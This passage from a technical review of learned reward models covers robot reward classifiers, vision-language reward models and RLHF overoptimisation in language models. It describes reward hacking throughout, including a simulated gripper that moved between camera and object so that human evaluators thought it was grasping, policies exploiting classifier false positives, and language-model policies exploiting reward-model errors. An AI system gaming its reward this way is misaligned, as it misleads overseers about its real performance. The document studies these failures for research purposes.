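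Two dangers remain. First, $V^*$ depends on the robot's body and surroundings, so an advantage learned before someone moves a wall will still favour the old route, for the same reason that AIRL's unsplit network did. Second, comparisons of equal-length clips cannot determine a constant offset, so the best action may have a learned advantage of 0.1 instead of 0. This shift is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but in a task that ends on success, a robot could earn more reward by delaying success.

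This argument applies only where people give the labels, so it cannot explain the relearning failures in simulation, where synthetic labellers added up the true reward. The retraining experiments with hidden true rewards almost never used human labellers.

### Which failures the theory explains

The results on coverage explain exploitation well. In Atari, the learned and true rewards agreed on a trained agent's behaviour, but new agents collapsed after finding behaviour that agent had not shown. In the "stay inside" grid, the overrated cells were in the half that the sampler rarely entered. The Reacher arm spun faster than in any recording. In all three cases, the learned reward had a small error on the data, but its best policy reached states with little data, as with place B.

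The HalfCheetah result is harder to explain with the regret bounds. Larger sampler budgets produced data with fewer clips of poor running, which weakens the bounds' guarantees about behaviour outside the skilled range and so fits the direction of the result. But the bounds compare policies by their returns and don't account for how an algorithm finds them. If the relearners failed because the reward gave too little guidance, they could have failed even with a STARC distance near zero. The bounds have the same difficulty with Tien and colleagues' HalfCheetah reward, which was learned from 52,326 comparisons and ranked the expert correctly but still trained a poor policy.

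The theory also doesn't predict when a policy will start exploiting an error in the reward. In the glucose simulation of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the repaired reward worked for as long as the repair loop had trained on it and then began to fail, but a worst-case bound is the same before and after that point.

McKinney and colleagues report EPIC distances only for the gridworld. Measuring them for the HalfCheetah rewards too, on transitions from an untrained policy, would take far less computation than training the relearners did. If the rewards from the largest budgets were far from the true reward on those transitions, the network had probably learned to score an untrained policy's movements incorrectly. If they were close, the rewards were more likely hard to learn from.

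## Learned visual rewards in robotics

In most of the experiments so far, the reward network received exact numbers from a simulator, such as joint angles and distances. A real robot usually has cameras instead, and no instrument measures the true reward. Researchers who train such robots mostly discover a bad reward by watching the robot misbehave, so their papers contain fewer controlled tests and more failures that the team noticed and fixed during the project.

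### The gripper in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the comparison method, describes one of the best-known failures. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while people judged video clips of its attempts. Instead, it moved its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

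The gripper's labels were wrong, whereas the spinning Reacher arm resulted from correct labels that the network generalised badly. Christiano and colleagues recommend labelling throughout training, but more comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the gripper mistake. A synthetic labeller with access to the simulator's state would not have made it. The announcement gives no figures, so the example shows that people can be fooled in this way but not how often.

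### Success classifiers and false positives

Many robot tasks end in a state that is easy to photograph, such as a mug on a coaster. A user can collect images of success and failure and train a classifier to tell them apart. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the logarithm of the classifier's predicted probability of success as the reward. A predicted probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and 0.01 gives −4.6.

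Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the images that random movement produces. A robot that takes 25,000 steps will encounter about 25 of these false positives. Reinforcement learning then makes the actions that led to them more likely, so an error that hardly affects the classifier's accuracy can determine what the robot does. According to Singh and colleagues, a fixed classifier avoids this only if its examples of failure cover all possible states. Nobody can collect images of every possible failure, so the usual remedies gather new examples while the policy trains.

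A classifier can also give too little guidance. If its output jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at the edge of success, an untrained policy receives nearly the same reward everywhere. Singh and colleagues smooth the output by training on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. This greatly improved performance in simulated door opening and ball picking but slightly reduced it in mug pushing.

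### The policy's own states as examples of failure

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced a method called VICE that finds false positives automatically. The user supplies only examples of success. Each round then has three steps:

1. The current policy acts, and the method records the states it visits.
2. The classifier learns to distinguish the success examples from those recorded states, all of which count as failures.
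3. Reinforcement learning updates the policy on the new classifier's reward.

If the policy keeps visiting a state that the learned reward mistakes for success, images of that state are added to the training data as failures, and its reward falls. Images of real successes are also added as failures, but they appear among the user's examples of success too, which keeps their reward up. VICE uses the discriminator from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, so the learned reward can still distinguish success from failure when the policy succeeds.

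Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained to distinguish success states from states visited by a random policy. The table gives the final distance to the goal in three simulated tasks, averaged over five trials. The last column shows results for a policy trained on a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
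| Maze, from images | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant, from joint angles and position | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder, from images | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The Ant started 3 metres from its goal, and training on the fixed classifier barely brought it closer. In a variant that required reaching the goal only once, the Ant trained on the fixed classifier finished 3.93 metres away, further than where it started. VICE did better than the true reward in two tasks, probably because its reward rises as the robot approaches the goal, whereas the true reward is 0 until the robot arrives.

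The fixed-classifier column is in effect a retraining test, since a new policy was trained on a frozen reward and scored by true distance. But the only failures in this classifier's training data were random ones, so it resembles the reward models that Christiano and colleagues trained on early labels alone. The VICE column gives the score of the policy that generated samples for training the classifier, and does not show whether the final classifier could be used to train another policy.

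### Asking a person about the highest-scoring images

VICE needs the user's examples to cover the ways to succeed, because it treats any other success as a failure. Fu and colleagues supplied 1,000 examples for the maze, 500 for the Ant and 10,000 for pushing. Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples needed by having the robot query a person about a few of the states it reached.

Singh and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), starts from a classifier. At fixed intervals, it takes the images collected since the last query and picks the one with the highest predicted probability of success. It asks the user whether that image shows success, adds the answer to the data and retrains the classifier. RAQ queries high-scoring images because the policy seeks out high-scoring states, so a false positive does damage there. Singh and colleagues also tried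 asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain, but this worked less well. Unlike ReQueST's synthesised queries, RAQ's images all come from states the robot has reached.

VICE-RAQ combines the two methods. VICE already labels every visited state as a failure, so a user's answer changes the data only when it is "yes". The queries in RAQ mainly remove false positives, while those in VICE-RAQ correct the labels of successful states that the classifier would otherwise learn to reject.

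Singh and colleagues tested all of this on a physical robot arm that received only camera images, using 80 success examples per task. Training took about 90 minutes and 25 queries for pushing a mug onto a coaster, 4 hours and 50 queries for draping a cloth over a box, and 3 hours and 75 queries for putting a book on a shelf. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
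|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bookshelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fixed classifier failed completely, which is consistent with policies exploiting it, but a success rate cannot show whether a policy exploited the classifier or received too little guidance from it. In the simulated door task, policies trained on the true success signal also failed with most seeds, apparently because they were rewarded too rarely. The physical experiments did not include policies trained on the true success signal for comparison.

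A hand-written reward failed in a more obvious way. When Singh and colleagues rewarded the arm for bringing its gripper close to the right final position, it moved there in a straight line without draping the cloth over the box. The reward has to depend on the cloth itself, which is a good reason to use images even though they introduce new errors.

### Drawing progress curves on new robot data

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people draw a curve from 0 to 1 over a video of the robot, showing how close it was to finishing at each moment. These curves record partial progress, which yes-or-no answers don't. Rahtz and colleagues later used similar curves to label ReQueST's clips.

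Annotators agreed well about which moments in an episode were better but differed in the scale of their curves. The reward network therefore learns mainly from the order of frames within an episode. If a person's curve is more than 0.2 higher at frame $q$ than at frame $t$, the loss is

$$\max\{0,\ \hat r(x_t)-\hat r(x_q)+0.1\},$$

where $x_t$ and $x_q$ are the two frames. If the network outputs 0.50 for the worse frame and 0.55 for the better one, the loss is 0.05, and it reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.1. A second term pushes the output above 0.9 for frames that the curve marks as successful and below 0.7 for the others.

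The trained network then assigns rewards to a large set of old recordings, including some made for other tasks. A policy trains on these recordings alone, and the robot runs it only after training. In early rounds, the policies often exploited high rewards that the network gave to unwanted behaviour, which Cabi and colleagues call delusions. An annotator then drew reward curves for some of the episodes that showed the problem, and the team retrained the reward network and trained a new policy. They usually repeated this two or three times per task.

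Unlike VICE, this procedure tests a fixed reward in each round by training a policy on it and having a person judge the result on a physical robot. The rewards for the final policies drew on between 585 and 1,201 annotated episodes per task. These policies lifted a familiar green block in 80 per cent of trials and stacked it on a red one in 60 per cent. When the training data contained no green objects, the rates were 50 and 40 per cent. The robot also lifted a cloth in 74 per cent of 50 trials. In a separate experiment, the team refined the reward and policy together while the robot practised inserting a USB key. Over three repetitions, the robot reached a success rate above 80 per cent within eight hours, using 100 annotated demonstrations and about 65 further curves.

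### How much a robot's success rate can reveal

These results involve real cameras, friction, deformable cloth and people's judgements, which most simulated tests leave out, but they are also much harder to trace back to the reward. For example, Cabi and colleagues kept the reward function fixed and changed only the recordings available to the policy. Lifting succeeded in 80 per cent of trials when the policy trained on all the recordings and in none when it trained only on lifting episodes. A researcher who saw only the second result might have blamed the reward, even though it was usable.

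The number of trials is also small. A policy that succeeds three times in four would complete ten trials in a row about 6 per cent of the time, so a fairly unreliable policy could score 100 per cent. Repeated trials of one policy also give little evidence of whether the training would work again. In simulation, where Singh and colleagues used five random seeds, RAQ and VICE each solved the door task with some seeds and failed with others. Differences such as 60 against 0 per cent on the physical robot could therefore be partly luck.

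The published figures also don't show how common exploitation was. Cabi and colleagues briefly tried the most promising policies on the robot and measured success rates for the final ones. They describe delusions as frequent in early rounds but don't count them, so nobody can compare their frequency with the failure rates in the simulated experiments. Other teams presumably fixed similar problems without mentioning them, and an exploit that looked like success to the person watching would not have been recorded.

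### Vision-language models as ready-made rewards

Researchers have to collect success images and progress curves again for each task. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text, could in principle make this unnecessary. It receives a video of the robot and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and returns a score.

A general-purpose model's false positives can be enough to ruin training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment in which an existing model used camera images and a standard prompt to judge whether a robot had assembled a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task according to the true reward. Because both rewards were recorded, this is a clear case of exploitation, though only one illustrative example.

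Researchers more often evaluate these models on existing videos. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of physical robot. People checked the correct score for each episode, from 1 (no progress) to 5 (success), and the benchmark measures each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its scores and the correct ones. Most robot datasets contain mainly successes, so the team created failures by pairing videos with instructions the robot had not carried out or by cutting videos short. They also trained two models, the larger named RoboReward-8B, on 45,000 scored episodes. The two ranked first and fourth of the 22, ahead of some much bigger general-purpose models, but no model was reliable on every kind of task.

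Average error doesn't distinguish high scores for failed episodes, the mistake that matters most for training, from less harmful mistakes. Over 100 episodes, a model that gives 10 episodes a score of 5 when they deserve a 1 has an average error of 0.4, as does a model that gives 40 episodes a score of 4 when they deserve a 5. The first model gives a policy a way to earn full reward without doing the task, while the second only slightly lowers the reward for success.

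*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, makes the same distinction between uses of a score. Average accuracy is enough for choosing among recordings made without regard to the score, but a training reward must have no region that a policy can exploit, because training searches for one. The survey also notes that researchers usually report agreement with human judgements as a single number, without a confidence interval or the human judges' own error rate. An agreement rate also applies only to the kind of video on which it was measured. One judging model was eight percentage points less accurate on generated videos than on real recordings of the same tasks.

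Some evidence suggests that a reward model's accuracy on recordings helps predict training results. Lee and colleagues took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, measured their errors on held-out episodes, and used each to fine-tune a policy on three simulated tasks. The correlation between accuracy and the final policies' performance was 0.83. They also trained physical robots using rewards from RoboReward-8B. The robots performed better than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and came closer to their performance with human rewards.

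The correlation seems to conflict with the results of Tien and colleagues, whose most accurate reward networks sometimes trained the worst policies. One reason may be that Lee and colleagues included an untrained base model and early versions, and rewards that differ so widely are easy to rank. Their fine-tuning method also adjusts only the random input to an existing policy, so it can find exploits only among movements the policy can already produce.

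### A policy that opens the wrong drawer

In September 2026, Wan and colleagues, whose literature search had ended in early July, wrote that no controlled study had yet measured how agreement and trained performance diverge for robots. In October, Luo, Xu and colleagues published *CriticHack* (2026), the most thorough test of this kind so far. They froze a vision-language reward model, trained policies against it, and scored the behaviour from the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which the reward model never received.

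The robot had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open, and an attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and did not complete the task. The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Each training run started from the same partly competent policy and used 5,040 attempts.

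One group of policies trained on Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames and the instruction. Another trained on RoboReward-8B, and a control group trained on the simulator's own measure of task completion. The table shows outcomes as percentages, from 512 simulated attempts per policy and 120 attempts per row on a physical arm. The last row is for a repaired version of Robometer.

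| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Repaired Robometer | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Training on Robometer made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer, a problem that tracking success alone would not have revealed. The rate of wrong-drawer failures was 9.2 percentage points (±3.8) higher than with training on task completion, over five runs for each reward.

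Robometer's accuracy on the starting policy's attempts looked good too. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, but higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time. The overall figure is an average,

$$A=\lambda A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}},$$

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Here λ is about 0.17, so the model's near-guessing on those failures had little effect on the total. Robometer's published training procedure also ends an attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, that test accepted 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures and only 73 per cent of real successes.

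These results nearly meet the test that Tien and colleagues used for a misidentified reward. Policies trained on Robometer scored higher on Robometer than those trained on task completion, yet succeeded less often. But the gap in success was only 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. The rise in wrong-drawer failures is much clearer evidence of a fault, and a test that measured only success would have missed it.

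### Why success and failure rise together

Luo and colleagues explain the result using a Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength β. Under this penalty, the best policy reweights each trajectory τ by $e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta}$. When the penalty is strong, any outcome whose average reward exceeds the overall average becomes more common.

Under Robometer, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining failures, which made up most of the attempts, must therefore have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt had scored its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to about 30 per cent of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to about 23 per cent. Wrong-drawer failures would increase even though the reward ranks success first, because both groups would replace some of the low-scoring failures.

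The explanation also held in a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions. Before training any policies, Luo and colleagues used the explanation to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent, while in each of the other two it fell from 18 per cent to zero.

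This suggests a check that researchers can run with little effort before training. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes and look for failures that the learned reward scores above the attempts those failures could replace. The check was correct in all nine comparisons that Luo and colleagues ran, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

To fix this, Luo and colleagues have the simulator move every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position after each attempt, render the images again, and pass them to Robometer. If the robot opens the upper drawer by mistake, it earns no reward because the drawer appears untouched. The repaired reward did as well as the task-completion signal in simulation, but it needs a simulator that can reset objects. Luo and colleagues also recommend training reward models on examples of the right action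 applied to the wrong object. RoboReward's training data already included videos paired with instructions the robot did not follow, yet RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, so the examples may need to target this specific confusion.

The learned behaviour carried over from simulation to the physical arm, where wrong-drawer failures differed by 14.2 points between Robometer and task completion. Because all the training took place in simulation, these results do not show what a policy would exploit if it optimised the reward on a real robot's camera images. Every run also began with a policy that could sometimes open the right drawer, so the experiment cannot show whether these rewards give enough guidance to a randomly initialised policy, the setting in which the HalfCheetah relearners struggled.

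The check also covers only the kinds of failure someone has thought to label. A gripper that blocked the camera's view of the object would have counted among the other failures, whose low average could hide a few very high scores. It would be sensible to also have someone watch the highest-scoring failures of every kind, as long as that person has a better view than the reward model's camera.

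## What the control experiments anticipated about language-model reward models

Developers train language models to be useful assistants partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that Christiano and colleagues built for simulated robots. The language model, which is the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. RLHF fails in several of the ways that learned rewards fail in control, but only some of the control experiments came early enough to have anticipated these failures.

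### Which results came first

Christiano and colleagues published their test of early labels in 2017, and Ibarz and colleagues froze their Atari rewards in 2018. Neither result came before every use of human feedback in language. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists a 2018 machine translation study among its predecessors, but the earliest learned rewards it describes for summarisation date from 2019. One of those projects, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), explains the danger much as the control researchers had, as a large distribution shift that occurs when a reward model trained on the starting policy's samples scores a very different policy.

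The later control experiments anticipated much less, because they came out well after Stiennon and colleagues had shown a language model exploiting its reward. Tien and colleagues released their study in April 2022. McKinney and colleagues released theirs in January 2023 and cite the Stiennon result as prior work.

Language-model papers also cite robotics work. Stiennon and colleagues compare their failure to the behaviour that Cabi and colleagues had reported on physical robots. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2017 robotics paper and the 2020 summarisation paper, and Amodei also worked on the frozen Atari rewards. The language researchers therefore knew about the earlier failures. By October 2026, robotics research was also drawing on language-model results, which Luo and colleagues cited as background for their test with the two drawers.

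### Overoptimisation

Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. To find out how far a policy could safely optimise a reward model, they trained policies on an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty for departing from the starting policy. Labellers then compared the results with summaries the posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them much less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Language researchers call this overoptimisation. The frozen Atari rewards had produced the same gap between predicted and true performance two years earlier.

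Measuring the effect at many points with human labels is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The design is the same as in HalfCheetah, with the gold model in place of the formula for speed and torque.

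They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed a different curve for each:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In both curves, α controls the early gain and β the later decline.

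For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at $d=2$, where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5), or 1. This is a divergence of 4, reached by choosing among about 150 responses. Choosing among 60,000 responses gives a divergence of about 10, so $d$ is 3.16 and the gold score falls to about 0.66, even though the proxy score of the chosen response keeps rising.

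Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results at up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing.

The control experiments had already shown the rise and fall, but not how regular it was. However, the formula is of limited help to a user who has only human labels, because estimating α and β requires gold scores at many points along the curve.

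Earlier work on hand-written rewards, summarised by McKinney and colleagues, found that more capable agents sometimes scored higher on the flawed reward but worse on the true one. Gao and colleagues found little difference between language-model policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although they had expected the larger one to overoptimise faster. Both reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

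*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The study measured quality by another language model's judgements. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiment as its closest empirical predecessor, and notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

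Language-model reward models still fail in this way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces a case of overoptimisation to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which played the same role as joint speed did for the Reacher arm.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Tien and colleagues found that some reward networks with near-perfect accuracy on held-out comparisons trained worse policies than less accurate networks did. Researchers working on language models now often make the same complaint. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models.

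A formula in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) helps to explain why. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then deteriorates, because the very highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. The crossover comes at roughly

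$$n^{*}=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose the means differ by 1 and $\sigma_c$ is 1. With $\sigma_w$ at 1.3, a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 73 per cent of the time, and the crossover is at about 260 samples. With $\sigma_w$ at 1.5, the accuracy is still 71 per cent, but the crossover drops to about 7. These values are rough because the formula is a first-order approximation. Even so, a two-point difference in accuracy, which might barely show up on a benchmark, can change how much optimisation a reward model can withstand by a factor of more than 30.

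*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic recent check. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and not published before. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The best of the more than 100 reward models evaluated averaged 84.1.

One group of the benchmark's questions allows several correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a reward model should not strongly prefer "red" to "green". If it does, the policy gets more reward by always saying "red" than by varying its correct answers. Ordinary accuracy misses this preference, so the benchmark checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

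Scores on the benchmark correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling. They were also a useful signal for reinforcement learning, but performance could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different families of base model. Choosing the top-ranked reward model is therefore not enough. As in the control experiments, the value of a reward model depended on which policy optimised it.

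Gao and colleagues, however, found weak support for their guess that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more data or a larger network. But their reward models shared an architecture and a labeller, and ranged from nearly useless to quite good. The validation loss with 2,000 comparisons was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from random guessing. Models that differ so much in quality are easy to rank by almost any measure, as were the early and late versions of a robot reward model that Lee and colleagues compared.

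### Judging the best responses

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested whether reward models become less reliable as responses score higher. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of these models. The two models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust to this optimisation.

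The second reward model stands in for the true reward here, but it is a poor substitute if both models have learned the same mistake, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked crowdworkers to compare policies from different stages of training, the comparisons showed improvement, but it did not match the reward model's predictions.

Their final reward model predicted people's choices correctly 74 per cent of the time on responses from early models, 70 per cent on the best of several sampled responses, and 67 per cent on responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Missing coverage is an unlikely cause of the decline, because the model had trained on all three kinds of data. Two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, and people probably disagree about them more. The decline therefore does not by itself show that the model overrated any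 good responses.

A clearer coverage problem arose with harmful requests. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and, at each turn, chose the *more* harmful of two responses to continue the conversation. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few skilful replies to difficult requests, just as the early Pong clips contained few examples of skilful play. Policies trained on these rewards gave exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure.

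If McKinney and colleagues are right that the HalfCheetah data held too few clips of clumsy movement, its gap was the opposite of the one in Bai and colleagues' data. McKinney and colleagues mention the two results as related, and both may involve a reward model fitted to the wrong range of behaviour. But adding more of the best behaviour would help in Bai and colleagues' case and might make the HalfCheetah reward model worse.

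In theoretical work on language models, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that overoptimisation comes mainly from reward-model errors among high-scoring responses. In its simulations, a reward model with such errors could look acceptable while the policy stayed close to its starting point, but the policy's win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. The paper also concludes that a reward model needs only to rank high-quality responses correctly to guide reinforcement learning. This would not hold for a HalfCheetah relearner, which starts with uncoordinated movements, but it is more plausible for a language model that can already write a decent response.

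### Ensembles and shared mistakes

Averaging five reward networks removed the relearning failures in the small "stay inside" grid. Later the same year, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued for ensembles of language-model reward models, using the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the promising version combined an ensemble with conservative optimisation. For example, the policy can be rewarded with the lowest score from any member, so that an exploit succeeds only if every member scores it highly.

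*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion. It used human preference data instead of synthetic labels. It compared ensembles whose members differed only in the last stage of training with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately, meaning that each first learned from a large body of text on its own. Ensembles reduced exploitation, but several exploits remained.

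Shared pretraining is a likely reason, and a calculation shows how much it can matter. In the earlier grid calculation, averaging five networks with independent errors brought the highest random value down to 1.2, safely below the best visited cell's 2. If the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sqrt{0.5+\frac{0.5}{5}}\approx 0.77,$$

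and the highest value is about 2.1, which is enough to attract the policy again. Even an unlimited number of such networks would bring it down only to about 1.9.

The problem persists in recent experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) had several language models judge a policy's solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ensemble made the reward smoother, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as it had with a single judge. Because the problems have known answers, this is unusually direct evidence of exploitation.

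Pretraining also creates a dilemma in choosing a reward model. Malik and colleagues recommend one from the same family as the policy, because a mismatch can make training fail. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a policy with the same pretraining as its reward model could exploit their shared blind spots, though it notes that earlier findings suggest this without testing it. This dilemma did not arise with the simulated robots, because their policy and reward networks usually started from random weights, so they shared no knowledge of the world.

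### Fresh labels during training

Continued labelling is the remedy that carried over most directly from control to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* collected labels throughout training at a decreasing rate, as Christiano and colleagues had done. Three quarters of the labels to be added after the start were due by the halfway point of training. New labels were important for summarisation but unnecessary for simpler tasks that changed only the style of the text.

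Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless replaced continuous labelling with large batches collected between rounds of training, and they supervised the labellers closely. In the 2019 project, labellers had preferred summaries that copied from the source. The researchers disagreed with them, but fresh labels kept reinforcing the copying. As with the gripper in front of the camera, more labels did not help when labellers favoured the wrong behaviour.

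Bai and colleagues ran an experiment that is missing from the HalfCheetah work. They kept the number of comparisons and the training settings fixed and changed only which policies produced the responses. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early responses. The other learned from an equal number, split evenly among early responses, the best of several samples, and responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data, so the mix of responses made the difference.

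Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate what repeated labelling should gain. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\,d\,\log k.$$

The second stage adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so each new round of labels adds less than the last. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up.

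Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of labelling and training. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 instructions, and a policy with 410 million parameters trained against much smaller reward models. Overoptimisation decreased over four rounds but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample.

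The robot experiments left open whether it helps to restart the policy in each round of labelling. Wolf and colleagues compared different starting points within one experimental design. Restarting from the original policy was robust, while policies that carried over weights from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. This makes it more likely that the inherited policy was part of the problem for Tien and colleagues, who never restarted theirs. However, restarting also throws away useful progress.

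The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists the need to compare the current model's own responses as one of the two main challenges in preference data. The other is the cost and complexity of collecting the comparisons.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a HalfCheetah policy, which starts by twitching, a language model starts with a command of grammar, facts and common styles of writing. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. They suggest that the policy was changing only slightly and mostly concentrating on responses it could already give. A policy that changes this little is less likely to reach behaviour that no labeller has seen.

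Researchers often add a penalty to keep it that way. Stiennon and colleagues trained on

$$R(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the post, $y$ is the summary and β here sets the strength of the penalty. If the new policy makes a summary 100 times as likely as the starting policy did, the penalty is 4.6β.

The penalty may matter less than its wide use suggests. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty averaged less than 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty, like stopping training early, limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings.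 The penalty that Tien and colleagues tried relied on a classifier, which the policy could exploit, whereas this one is calculated from the starting policy's known probabilities.

Text is discrete, so a search cannot adjust a word slightly as it can a joint angle. Best-of-n sampling is a simple alternative. It draws every candidate from the starting policy, so it does not have to estimate how realistic the candidates are, as ReQueST did for its generated trajectories.

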